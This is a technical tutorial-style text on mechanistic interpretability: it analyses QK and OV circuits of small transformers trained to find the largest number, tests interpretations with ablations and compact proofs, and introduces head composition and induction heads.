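Faint patterns in a heat map are hard to judge by eye, and inspecting 151 heat maps is tedious. Three summaries are useful, each for a different kind of pattern.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is the natural choice for columns that brighten. It writes a table M as a sum of simpler tables:

M = σ₁ u₁ v₁^T + σ₂ u₂ v₂^T + …

Each u has one number per row of the table, each v has one number per column, and all of these vectors have length 1. The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on are never negative and are ordered from largest to smallest. Within one term, every row is the same pattern v multiplied by σ and by that row's number in u. If σ₁ is much larger than σ₂, a single pattern describes nearly the whole table.

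In a QK table, roughly equal numbers in u₁ mean that the query token makes little difference. If the numbers in v₁ also rise steadily, the head attends more to larger tokens. Reversing the signs of both u₁ and v₁ leaves their product unchanged, so a falling v₁ with a negative u₁ describes the same table as a rising v₁ with a positive u₁.

SVD is much less useful for a diagonal pattern. A table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values that are all 1, so no term stands out. A simple alternative is the share of rows whose largest entry is on the diagonal. If the share is 100%, attending to any token raises that token's logit the most. The share doesn't measure the size of the lead, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 20. It also gives rarely used rows the same weight as common ones. It therefore helps to report the average lead as well and check which rows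 fail.

The third summary, the copying score, uses eigenvalues. A vector v is an eigenvector of the OV table M, with eigenvalue λ, if vM = λv. When λ is positive, a certain weighted combination of source tokens raises the logits of the same combination of output tokens. The score is

copying score = Σ Re(λ_i) / Σ |λ_i|

where Re(λ_i) is the real part of an eigenvalue and |λ_i| is its magnitude. It equals 1 if all the non-zero eigenvalues are positive and −1 if they are all negative. For a random table it should be near 0, since positive and negative eigenvalues are about equally common and many are complex. The numerator is also the sum of the table's diagonal entries, so the score is closely related to the brightness of the diagonal.

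Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarise the 12 heads of a one-layer language model and concluded that 10 were significantly copying. Inspecting the tables by hand gave the same impression. The eigenvalues are practical to compute even with a vocabulary of 50,000, because W_E W_V W_O W_U has the same non-zero eigenvalues as W_O W_U W_E W_V, which is only a 64 × 64 matrix when each head has 64 dimensions.

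However, Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues do not prove that a head copies. A table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy. Here is an example with two tokens:

| Source token | Effect on output 0 | Effect on output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying score is 1, the maximum. But the head favours output 1 whichever token it attends to. Even attending to token 0 lowers the logit of 0 and raises the logit of 1. Centring the rows changes the eigenvalues to 0 and 1, which leaves the score at 1. The share of rows with their largest entry on the diagonal does reveal the problem, because it is only one half.

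Centring is still necessary. A two-token table with 5 in every cell has no effect on the model's answers, but its eigenvalues are 10 and 0, which also give a score of 1. Centring sets every entry to 0 and removes this false signal.

What should count as copying is also debatable. In slightly larger language models, Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that pass on a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words without copying the words themselves. The question is simpler for a task like finding the largest number, because the head has to reproduce one exact token.

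### A model that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-head models to find the largest number in a list. Each model trained on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of all possible lists. The main model below is the one they interpreted in detail.

In the main model's QK table, the columns brighten from left to right, and the rows look very similar. The head therefore attends more to larger tokens, almost regardless of the query token. SVD supports this reading, since the largest singular value is about 7,440 and the second is just under 15. Across all the models, the averages are about 7,800 and 13.

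The query side of the first term is nearly constant, with values of about 0.124. Each entry would be 0.125 in a vector of length 1 with 64 equal entries. The values on the key side increase almost linearly with the token's value. After division by the square root of the head's dimension, an increase of 1 in the key token raises the attention score by 1.236 on average. A token therefore gets about e^1.236, or 3.44, times as much attention as the token one below it.

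The singular values can be converted into the units of attention scores. If the key side were a straight line centred on zero, its entries would rise by about 0.00677 per token. The score would then rise by 7,800 × 0.1243 × 0.00677 / √32, or about 1.16 per token, which is close to the measured 1.236. A typical entry in the second term adds only about 13 × 1/8 × 1/8 / √32, or 0.04, to a score.

The rows differ slightly, giving the heat map faint light and dark horizontal bands. Gross and colleagues take these to mean that some query tokens focus attention on larger tokens better than others. We can estimate the variation from the SVD. A vector of 64 numbers with an average of 0.1243 and a length of 1 must vary by roughly 11% around that average. In the main model, the score rises by 1.22 per token, so this rise should vary by about 0.13 between query tokens, and Gross and colleagues measured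 a standard deviation of 0.13.

The OV table has a bright diagonal. On average, an off-diagonal entry is about 21.7 below the diagonal entry in its row, so the head copies the tokens it attends to. The entries in the remaining tables are small by comparison. Those in the position part of the QK table average about 0.31 after scaling, while a row of the token part spans about 78. Entries in the direct path average about 2.5.

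Using these averages, the model's procedure comes to four lines:

```
score(key)    = 1.236 * value(key)
weights       = softmax(scores of the four keys)
logit(output) = 21.7 * total weight on that token
answer        = output with the highest logit
```

The logits here are relative to a token that is not in the list. On the list 12, 40, 7, 25, the score of 40 is about 18.5 higher than the score of 25 (15 × 1.236). The 25 therefore gets about nine billionths as much attention as the 40, and the smaller numbers get even less. As a result, the logit for 40 is higher than that of every other output, by 21.7 on average. Most lists are about this easy, because the largest number in a random list is on average about 13 above the second largest.

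### Why small tokens hardly matter

Copying fails for the smallest tokens. In the main model, the diagonal entry is the largest in its row for tokens 6 to 63, but not for tokens 0 to 5. Across the 151 models, copying starts to work at an average token value of 6.6, with a standard deviation of 1.2.

The rows for 0 to 6 matter only when the head attends to those tokens, and a small token gets almost no attention if the list contains a much larger one. In a list with a 5 and a 30, for example, the 5's score is about 31 lower than the 30's. The rows therefore matter only if the largest of the four numbers is below 7 or just above that. Of the 16.8 million lists, 7^4 = 2,401, or about 0.014%, contain only numbers below 7.

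The rarity of these lists probably also explains the failure. A random sample of 384,000 lists contains about 55 whose largest number is below 7, so training had little opportunity to improve those rows. About 90% of rows have their largest entry on the diagonal, but this figure greatly understates how reliable the copying is in practice.

### The hardest lists

The head has most difficulty when the largest number appears once and the other three are all one below it. Take one 40 and three 39s. The 40's score is 1.236 above each 39's, so its attention weight is

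3.44 / (3.44 + 1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.53

The three 39s share the remaining 0.47. Attending to 40 favours output 40 over output 39 by an average of 21.7, and attending to 39 does the reverse. The margin is therefore

0.534 × 21.7 − 0.466 × 21.7 ≈ 1.5

The difficulty comes from having a close competitor in several places. The table gives the same calculation for some easier lists:

| Numbers in the list | Attention on 40 | Lead of 40 over its closest competitor |
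|---|---|---|
| 40, 39, 5, 5 | 0.77 | 11.9 |
| 40, 39, 39, 5 | 0.63 | 5.7 |
| 40, 39, 39, 39 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| 40, 38, 38, 38 | 0.80 | 12.9 |

To outweigh three 39s, the 40 must get more than three times as much attention as each of them. The score must therefore rise by more than ln 3, about 1.10, per token. The average rise of 1.236 is only slightly higher. If the standard deviation across query tokens is 0.13, a query token one standard deviation below the main model's average of 1.22 gives a rise of 1.09, and the head slightly favours 39.

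A margin of 1.5 is also small enough that the tables that were negligible earlier can affect the answer. The direct path's entries average about 2.5, so it could reverse a lead of 1.5 by raising 39 and lowering 40. Its heat map has vertical bands that favour larger numbers and a weak diagonal that favours the query token. The diagonal would tend to help if the 40 comes last in the list, since the 40 is then the query token, and to hurt if a 39 comes last.

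Position can matter just as much. The four entries in a row of the position table sum to zero because the position vectors have had their average removed. Suppose the 40 is at a position that lowers its score by 0.31. The other three positions must raise their scores by an average of about 0.10. If each rises by that amount, the difference between the scores shrinks from 1.236 to about 0.82. The 40 gets only 0.43 of the attention, and 39 wins by about 3. Yet Gross and colleagues found that position has almost no effect on overall accuracy, because few lists are this close.

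The leads in the OV table also vary around their average of 21.7. In the main model, Gross and colleagues found that when the head attends only to the largest number, the strongest wrong output is typically 7 or more below the right one. If 39 and 40 raise each other's logits, so that both leads are 7 instead of 21.7, the margin falls to about 0.5. A third number could even win. Suppose the leads between 39 and 40 are still 21.7, the two diagonal entries are equal, and 41 is 7 below the diagonal in both rows. The logit of 41 is then 7 below the diagonal value, while the logit of 40 is about 10 below it, because nearly half the attention goes to the 39s.

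To see when such details stop mattering, Gross and colleagues compared the lead of 7 with the most that another token could raise a wrong output relative to the right one. The highest and lowest entries in an OV row are typically about 43 apart. A token one below the largest gets about a third as much attention as the largest, so it could raise a wrong output by about 13, which is more than the lead. A token three below the largest could raise it by only 1.1. Three such tokens together could add only about 3.3, so the head normally still gives the right answer.

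Only 252 lists are like the one with a 40 and three 39s, because there are 63 possible largest numbers and four places to put each. The training sample contained about six of these lists on average, so training put little pressure on the models to get them right. They also account for few of the mistakes. The average accuracy of 99.92% corresponds to about 13,400 wrong answers per model over all possible lists. Even if a model failed on all 252 of these lists and on all 2,401 lists with nothing above 6, that would explain only about a fifth of those errors. A minority of the models probably make most of the mistakes, since the average accuracy is only 0.08 percentage points below 100% but the standard deviation is 0.15 points.

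## Testing an interpretation and measuring the noise

The four-line account of the largest-number model is still a hypothesis, because it came from heat maps and averages, and a different procedure might fit the same averages. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes validation as the third step of reverse engineering, after taking a network apart and describing its parts. It defines understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve another practical goal. The tests below differ mainly in how easily a wrong or incomplete interpretation can pass them.

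### Removing tables

The easiest test is ablation, which means removing part of a model, or replacing it with zeros or an average, to see what depends on it. If a table is irrelevant, the model should work just as well without it. Gross and colleagues set the position scores (the EQKP table) to zero in all 151 of their models, and mean accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

A rise of 0.0001 in accuracy is a net gain of about 1,700 correct answers across the 16.8 million lists. The ablation could produce the same rise by correcting 5,000 answers and spoiling 3,300. Position scores could still decide the answers for close lists, such as one 40 and three 39s, so the answers are worth comparing list by list as well as in total.

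Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that researchers use "faithfulness" both for how well the remaining parts perform the task and for how closely they match the full model, including its mistakes. The models without position scores perform slightly better than the originals, but a measure of matching counts every changed answer against the interpretation, even if the change is a correction. Mueller and colleagues suggest that matching is more useful for explaining a model's full algorithm.

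The result also depends on what replaces the table. Zero is a natural choice for the position scores because each row already averages zero. In the direct path, however, vertical bands favour larger numbers whatever the query token is. Setting the direct path to zero removes that preference, while replacing every row with the average row keeps it and removes only the influence of the query token. Some researchers prefer to insert values that the model computes on another real input because, as Mueller and colleagues explain, the replaced part then only takes values that it would have in use.

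Ablation provides only weak evidence about the tables that remain. Someone who believed that the head attends to the smallest number would also predict that the position scores are irrelevant, so their interpretation would pass this test too. Removing tables one at a time can also make two tables look irrelevant if each can compensate for the loss of the other. A stricter test removes all the supposedly irrelevant tables together.

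### Replacing tables with ideal ones

To test the interpretation itself, the researcher builds the tables it describes, substitutes them for the learned ones, and runs the model again. For the largest-number model, each row of the ideal QK table would rise by 1.236 per token (after scaling), the ideal OV table would have 21.7 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and the other tables would be zero.

We can work out the accuracy of this ideal model without running it. Even on its hardest lists, such as one 40 and three 39s, the largest number gets 3.44 units of attention and its competitor gets 3, so the ideal model is right. Every other list is easier, so its accuracy is exactly 100%. The trained models come close, averaging 99.92%, or about 13,400 mistakes each. The ideal tables explain why the trained models are usually right, but none of their errors. Swapping in one ideal table at a time would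 help find where the errors come from.

A substitute can also match the original on familiar inputs but differ on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to close brackets in the right order. The training set had 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. They then simplified the second layer's attention and compared the simplified model's predictions with the original's.

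One simplification used SVD to reduce the head's queries and keys to a few dimensions. With only four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

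Another simplification, hard attention, gave all the attention to the key with the highest score and had the opposite effect. It matched the original well except on sequences nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better. The original sometimes gives the right bracket the highest score but spreads too much attention over other tokens. Hard attention would also hide the main weakness of the largest-number model, because the 40 would get all the attention even in a list with three 39s.

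Friedman and colleagues suggest that the low-dimensional version keeps coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and loses finer ones that matter for new inputs. They found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on other programming languages. The most striking gap came from simplifying a single head that copies earlier names, which left 75% of predictions on repeated names unchanged in Java but as few as 61% in unseen languages. They found no such gap on more deeply nested Java code. They simplified only one head at a time, so they did not measure the effect of simplifying a whole circuit.

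The danger that the substitute will differ from the original on new inputs is smaller for the largest-number model. Friedman and colleagues computed their SVD from queries and keys on 1,000 training sequences, whereas the SVD of a QK table uses the weights for every token. A researcher can also compare the original and the substitute on all 16.8 million lists, which leaves no input untested. For a sorting model with billions of possible inputs, random lists would rarely have large gaps between neighbours in sorted order, so one should test lists with such gaps separately.

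### Predicting failures

Researchers can test an interpretation more strictly by using it to predict which inputs a model will get wrong before anyone runs the model on them. The prediction has to come from the simplified description. The five complete tables reproduce the largest-number model exactly, so a prediction made from all of them would test only the researcher's arithmetic.

One such prediction, from the weak OV rows, is that the model should often fail on lists with only very small numbers. Another, from the QK table, is that query tokens whose scores rise too slowly should cause failures on lists like one 40 and three 39s. McDougall's sorting problem of October 2023 included a similar optional exercise, in which solvers could construct lists that the model would sort incorrectly.

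Such a test measures how many of the lists predicted to fail actually do, and how many of the model's failures were predicted. Lists with only small numbers and lists with three close competitors account for at most about a fifth of the average model's errors, so an interpretation that predicts only these failures is incomplete even if every prediction is right.

Repeating the tests on other seeds shows whether an interpretation describes the task's usual solution or one model's peculiarities. In the largest-number models, for example, a single pattern dominates the QK table across all 151 seeds. But repetition doesn't correct a bad measure, because a summary statistic that misses a certain kind of failure in one model can miss it in the others too.

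### Proofs as the strictest test

The compact proofs of Gross and colleagues make it hardest for researchers to overlook evidence against their interpretation. Each proof consists of a program that takes the model's weights and computes a number b, and a mathematical argument that the model's accuracy is at least b. The shorter the computation, the more compact the proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that these proofs can grade an explanation regardless of how a researcher arrived at it.

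Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation", which sets the unexplained parts of the model to whatever values would do the most damage, rather than to zero or an average as an ordinary ablation does. The guaranteed accuracy b should remain high if the interpretation covers the important parts of the model, but it falls if the interpretation leaves out something important.

The brute-force proof runs the model on every list and counts the right answers, without any interpretation. This takes about 2^47 operations and gives the exact accuracy, which is 0.9992 on average.

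The cubic proof takes its name from a cost that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It uses only the fact that the model consists of a QK circuit, an OV circuit and a direct path. Leaving position aside, suppose that attending to position j favours a certain wrong output over the right one by d_j, and that the direct path favours it by c. If s_j is the attention score, the wrong output wins when

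Σ_j e^(s_j) (d_j + c) > 0

Each position adds its own term to this sum. In the list 12, 40, 7, 25, the 40 is the largest number and the 25 is the query token. If the 12 has a larger term than the 7, replacing the 7 with another 12 can only help the wrong output, and vice versa. So if the model gets both 12, 40, 12, 25 and 7, 40, 7, 25 right, it must also get 12, 40, 7, 25 right.

The proof therefore only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the query token and one other. There are about 87,000 combinations of these, compared with 16.8 million lists. To reduce the computation further, Gross and colleagues assume the least favourable order for each combination. The computation takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees an accuracy of at least 0.953.

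The missing 4.6 percentage points are not necessarily mistakes by the model. Suppose the check fails when the three numbers before the query token are one 40 and two 39s. The proof then counts as a failure every list with that query token, one 40 and at least one 39 in the other two places. This includes lists with a 40, a 39 and a 5, which are much easier.

### Cheaper proofs and weaker guarantees

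To reduce the computation further, Gross and colleagues had to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. Their sub-cubic proofs use the finding that numbers far below the largest get little attention, whatever the query token is, so the OV rows for those numbers should hardly matter. The proofs group all numbers at least g below the largest and assume the worst OV row and the highest attention score in the group, even if the two belong to different numbers.

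Any list with a competitor closer than g counts as a failure. The share of lists without such a competitor is about ((65 − g)/64)^4, which is 88% for a gap of 3, 72% for a gap of 6 and 67% for a gap of 7. The best-known sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 70.2%, which corresponds to a required gap between 6 and 7, although the typical figures in the previous section suggested that 3 would normally be enough. The comparison is rough because the proof can use different gaps for different lists, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from lists with close competitors, which the proof can't show the model gets right.

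The 0.702 guarantee depends on the mean+diff trick, and falls to 0.349 without it. Suppose one table contributes either 10 or −10, depending on a token, and another contributes the opposite amount for the same token. Their sum is always 0. If we take the minimum of each table separately, we get −20, because the two minimums use different values of the token. The trick moves the average contribution for each token from one table to the other before taking the minimums, which gives the correct answer of 0. It works well when what remains in the first table is small.

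The remaining proofs are designed to avoid computing whole tables. The low-rank proofs use the SVD of the QK table, the direct path, or both. They calculate the main pattern exactly and bound the error from the rest. The quadratic proofs also avoid multiplying out the matrices that make up the QK error.

| Proof | Understanding or technique used | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
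|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 0.9992 | 2^47 | 2^30 |
| Cubic | Separate QK, OV and direct paths | 0.953 | 2^25 | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | Larger keys get more attention | 0.702 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, simpler | The same, without the mean+diff trick | 0.349 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank QK | One main pattern in the QK table | 0.675 | 2^22 | 2^12 |
| Low-rank QK, simpler | The same, with singular values alone limiting the error | 0.284 | 2^22 | 2^12 |
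| Low-rank direct path | One main pattern in the direct path | 0.633 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank direct path, simpler | The same, with singular values alone limiting the error | 0.0000034 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank QK and direct path | One main pattern in each | 0.610 | 2^21 | 2^13 |
| Low-rank QK and direct path, simpler | The same, with singular values alone limiting the error | 0.0000034 | 2^22 | 2^13 |
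| Quadratic QK | Main patterns in the matrices behind the QK table | 0.316 | 2^21 | 2^12 |
| Quadratic QK and direct path | The same, with a low-rank direct path | 0.283 | 2^21 | 2^13 |

The last column estimates the number of unexplained dimensions, which are the free numbers a proof has to take from the model because the interpretation doesn't supply them. A proof with fewer of them uses more understanding. Brute force needs 64 logits for each of 64^4 lists, or 2^30 numbers. The five tables behind the cubic proof have 12,800 entries in total, which rounds to 2^14.

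A guaranteed accuracy of 0.0000034 covers about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. There are 64 lists that repeat one number four times, and copying works for about 57 of the 64 numbers. The proof therefore probably guarantees correct answers only on lists that repeat a single number, where there is nothing to compare.

From the sub-cubic proof onwards, the number of operations hardly changes while the guarantee falls by more than half. Gross and colleagues could not find a way to check the OV table with fewer operations, so every proof still multiplies it out. They think this is partly because they don't understand how the model copies 64 tokens through a residual stream with only 32 dimensions.

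Compact proofs become more useful as lists get longer. Brute force for lists of 20 numbers would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate at around 2^70 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and guarantees accuracy of at least 94.1% for lists of five numbers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty.

### How small errors compound

The low-rank and quadratic proofs lose much of their strength to noise, the part of a table that the interpretation doesn't explain and that has no known structure. Suppose n unexplained errors, each of size e, affect the same logit. If they all have the same sign, the size of their total is n times e. If their signs are random and independent, they partly cancel. The average square of the total is n times e squared, so its typical size is about √n times e.

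| Number of errors, each of size 0.1 | Worst total | Typical total if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

A proof cannot use the smaller figure just because the errors look random. The weights of a trained model are fixed numbers, and training could have aligned the errors so that they add up instead of cancelling. Multiplying the matrices and checking the result can rule this out, but the compact proof was meant to avoid that computation.

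The same problem arises with a matrix. Let a be the row (1, 1), and let B have the rows (5, 0) and (0, 5). Then aB is (5, 5), and the difference between its two entries is 0. Gross and colleagues avoid the multiplication by adding up the largest difference within each row of B, weighted by the absolute value of the matching entry in a. This gives 5 + 5 = 10. It is a valid upper bound, but it doesn't account for the two rows cancelling out because they favour different columns.

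In the main largest-number model, Gross and colleagues removed the main patterns from the four matrices behind the QK table and measured the remaining error. The largest difference between two entries in any row of the error table was less than 1.85. They got an upper bound of about 10.7 on this difference using only the table's largest singular value, and about 43, more than 20 times the true figure, using only the largest singular values of the four separate matrices.

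Dividing these numbers by the square root of the head's dimension converts them to the units of attention scores, giving about 0.33, 1.9 and 7.6. The score rises by about 1.24 each time the token's value goes up by one, so the real error could cancel at most about a quarter of a step. The weakest limit allows an error of about six steps, so the proof can't rule out that the head attends more to a 34 than to a 40. Gross and colleagues got no useful guarantee from cruder approximations that keep only one pattern in each matrix.

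Later layers can magnify the problem. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how compact proofs could work with crosscoders, which describe a model's activations using features shared between layers. To bound the error at each layer, it multiplies the previous layer's bound by the most that the current layer can magnify a difference in its input, then adds any new error. If each layer can at most double a difference and adds a new error of 0.1, the bound is 0.7 after three layers and about 102 after ten. The actual error may never grow this way, because it need not lie in the direction that each layer magnifies most.

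### What a weak guarantee means

If a model has an accuracy of 0.9992 but the guarantee is only 0.30, the problem may be the interpretation or the way errors are added up. Gross and colleagues argue that poor bounds suggest gaps in our understanding and should improve as interpretability improves. But they also suspect that, in many cases, there is no short explanation of why random errors don't accumulate.

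There is some evidence that bounds measure the quality of an interpretation. When proofs treat the QK table as a single pattern, models whose tables are closer to a single pattern tend to get better guarantees. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, this closeness accounts for about 41% of the variation between models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* also cites work on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks that includes modular addition. In that work, a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for a proof of the same length. Later work can sometimes supply a missing explanation. For example, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) offers a formal proof of how an MLP layer carries out a computation that earlier work had only described.

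But the guarantee also depends on how clever the proof is. The mean+diff trick doubles the sub-cubic bound without changing the model, and lowering the limit on the QK error from 43 to 10.7 doesn't change the error itself. So 0.30 doesn't mean that someone understands 30% of the model. Comparisons between different types of proof are also misleading. Within one type, a more faithful interpretation gives a better bound, but across all the proofs, more understanding goes with worse bounds because it allows more compression, which loses information.

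Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with typical-case estimates. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, is pursuing this approach. In 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Some are transformers, but the three that ARC discusses in detail are recurrent networks, which process a sequence one number at a time and have no QK or OV circuits. Their task is to find the position of the second-largest number.

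ARC wants to estimate a model's accuracy by reasoning from its weights instead of running it on examples. The estimate doesn't have to be a guarantee. ARC judges it by its average squared error for a given amount of computation, compared with running the model on random inputs. On squared error alone, the ideal tables of the largest-number model do rather poorly. They predict 100% accuracy for every seed, and given the mean and spread of the real accuracies, the average squared error is about 0.0000029. Testing each model on about 280 random lists would give an equally good estimate.

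ARC also uses a stricter measure, surprise accounting, which counts in bits the facts about the weights that have to be checked for an explanation to hold. Its smallest example model has 10 parameters and makes about one error in 13,000 inputs. Checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights takes 14 bits, four comparisons take 4 more, and two near-equalities take 22. The 40-bit total is plausibly no more than training needed to select those weights, so ARC considers the model fully understood. A researcher could not list every case this way for a deeper model, because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth.

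Average-case estimates don't get very far even on models this small, so harsh accounting can't be the whole problem. ARC thinks it more or less understands a 32-parameter model, but not a 432-parameter model with 95.3% accuracy. In the larger model, ARC identified the roles of five of the 16 hidden neurons. These five keep track of running maximums, some with one recent number left out. Extending this idea gave a handmade model with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy, but ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to the handmade ones, and its approximation errors grew as it moved to more complex neurons. ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to estimate the 432-parameter model's accuracy as efficiently as random sampling does.

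## Following circuits through two layers

First-layer heads work directly on token and position embeddings, so a QK table and an OV table are enough to describe each one. A second-layer head also receives what the first-layer heads added to the residual stream. At the position of a 5, for example, the stream may contain information about the token before it, or about whether an earlier 5 exists. For a second-layer head, the same two tables therefore cover only the part of its behaviour that comes directly from the embeddings.

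### Three kinds of composition

A second-layer head multiplies the residual stream by W_Q, W_K and W_V, so a first-layer head's output can affect its queries, keys or values. Elhage and colleagues call these effects Q-, K- and V-composition.

| Kind | What the first-layer output changes | Example of what it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Q-composition | The second head's queries | Attending to copies of a token that an earlier head retrieved |
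| K-composition | The second head's keys | Attending to whichever token comes after a 5 |
| V-composition | The second head's values | Passing on a token that an earlier head has already moved once |

Q- and K-composition change where the second head attends, while V-composition changes what information it moves without affecting its attention pattern. Two heads linked by V-composition behave like one extra head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

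### Counting the paths

To write out the paths, let M_h = W_V W_O and B_h = W_Q W_K^T for a head h. The letter h stands for first-layer heads and g for second-layer heads. After the first layer, the residual stream at position j is

x_j = t_j W_E + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_jk t_k W_E M_h

Feeding this into the second layer and multiplying everything by W_U gives the logits as a sum of four kinds of term:

logits at i = t_i W_E W_U
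 + Σ_h Σ_k A^h_ik t_k W_E M_h W_U
 + Σ_g Σ_j A^g_ij t_j W_E M_g W_U
 + Σ_g Σ_h Σ_k (Σ_j A^g_ij A^h_jk) t_k W_E M_h M_g W_U

The first three lines contain the direct path and the ordinary OV tables of the heads in each layer. The last line contains the virtual heads, each with a combined OV table, W_E M_h M_g W_U, and an attention pattern that is the product of the two heads' patterns. For example, if both heads attend to the previous token, the virtual head attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, and suggest that virtual heads may already do this.

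The attention scores need an expansion of their own. The score from i to j in head g is x_i B_g x_j^T before scaling, and each x is a sum of 1 + H parts: the embedding and the outputs of H first-layer heads. Multiplying out gives (1 + H)^2 terms. The ones for K-composition are

Σ_h Σ_k A^h_jk t_i (W_E B_g M_h^T W_E^T) t_k^T

The rows of the table in brackets still stand for query tokens, but the columns now stand for the tokens that head h attended to from the key position, rather than the tokens at that position. For Q-composition, the rows change meaning instead, and the table is W_E M_h B_g W_E^T.

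| Terms in the logits | Number | With H = 3 | Terms in one second-layer QK circuit | Number | With H = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | 1 | 1 | No composition | 1 | 1 |
| One head, in either layer | 2H | 6 | Q- or K-composition alone | 2H | 6 |
| One head from each layer | H^2 | 9 | Q- and K-composition together | H^2 | 9 |
| Total | (1 + H)^2 | 16 | Total | (1 + H)^2 | 16 |

A two-layer model with three heads per layer needs 16 tables for the logits, 3 for attention in the first layer, and 16 for each of the three second-layer heads. That makes 67 tables, excluding position, compared with 3 for a one-layer, one-head model. With 12 heads per layer, the two-layer model would need 2,209.

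The tables are also less useful on their own than in a one-layer model, because where a second-layer head attends depends on the first-layer attention weights A^h as well, and these depend on the whole list.

### Ranking the pairs of heads

Most of these tables usually matter little, so it helps to find the important pairs of heads first. Elhage and colleagues score each pair by how much of the second head's input comes from directions that the first head writes to:

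score = ‖M_h X‖ / (‖M_h‖ ‖X‖)

Here X is B_g for Q-composition, B_g^T for K-composition and M_g for V-composition. The double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1.

Even random matrices overlap somewhat, so a raw score needs a baseline. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average score of random matrices of the same shapes. For a residual stream with d dimensions, that average is about 1/√d, or 0.036 with 768 dimensions and 0.18 with 32. A score of 0.15 would be high in their models and slightly below chance in the largest-number models. Most pairs of heads in the language model they analysed scored well below the random baseline.

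The ranking can still be wrong, because the score gives more weight to directions in which the matrices are large. Suppose the first head writes with strength 10 in one direction and strength 1 in another, and the second head uses only the weaker one. The score is about 0.1, but it would be about 0.995 if the second head used only the stronger one. Yet the weaker direction could identify the previous token, while the output along the stronger one could be nearly constant. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) discusses this direction-dependent scaling and offers an alternative that compares the subspaces the heads use.

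Averaging over dimensions can also hide a narrow channel between two heads. *Talking Heads* (2024) found heads in a language model that communicate through just one or two dimensions. This was true in one case of Q-composition and one of V-composition, but not in the case of K-composition it examined. If two heads each use 64 dimensions with equal strength and share exactly one, their composition score is 1/64, or about 0.016. In a 768-dimensional stream, that is less than half the random baseline, so a researcher who kept only pairs above the baseline would discard a perfectly aligned connection.

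The score also does not depend on the data, so it can be high even if the first head writes to the right directions at positions where the second head never attends. It has no sign either, so a high K-composition score is equally compatible with a head that attends to matching tokens and one that avoids them. The score is most useful for choosing which composed tables to read first.

The original ranking had a further problem. In a correction, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, explained that their software had reordered the matrices to save time. Reordering does not change the non-zero eigenvalues, but it can change the Frobenius norm. For example, if A has a single 1 in its top right corner and B a single 1 in its top left, AB is all zeros but BA is not. The faulty score responded strongly to one kind of K-composition and filtered out the rest, so the first diagram showed only one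 first-layer head composing with anything. The corrected diagram shows the same connection and some others.

Ablation gives a separate check on whether V-composition matters. Elhage and colleagues run the model once to record its attention patterns, then hold those patterns fixed in later runs. In the second run, every head computes its output but adds nothing to the residual stream, so the loss reflects only the direct path. In the third, each head adds the output it computed in the second run, which brings in the single-head paths but no virtual heads. The difference between this loss and the full model's loss measures the combined contribution of all the virtual heads. This contribution was small in their two-layer model, even though it had 144 virtual heads. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the test does not measure Q-composition or K-composition, and the model relied on K-composition.

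### The induction head

Given a sequence A B … A, an induction head raises the logit of B. It does this for any tokens A and B, so the model can repeat a pair it has never seen in training. A one-layer model can learn that B tends to follow A, or that tokens already in the text are likely to appear again. But it has no general way to attend to "the token after the last A", because in the first layer the key at B's position contains nothing about A.

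The two-layer solution that Elhage and colleagues found uses K-composition. A first-layer head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token forward. The second-layer head then compares the current token with these copies. In a made-up example with a start token at position 0, the composed QK table has 5 on the diagonal (after scaling) and 0 elsewhere, and the other QK terms are zero.

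| Position | Token | Token copied from the position before | Score from the final A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 1 | A | start | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.974 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

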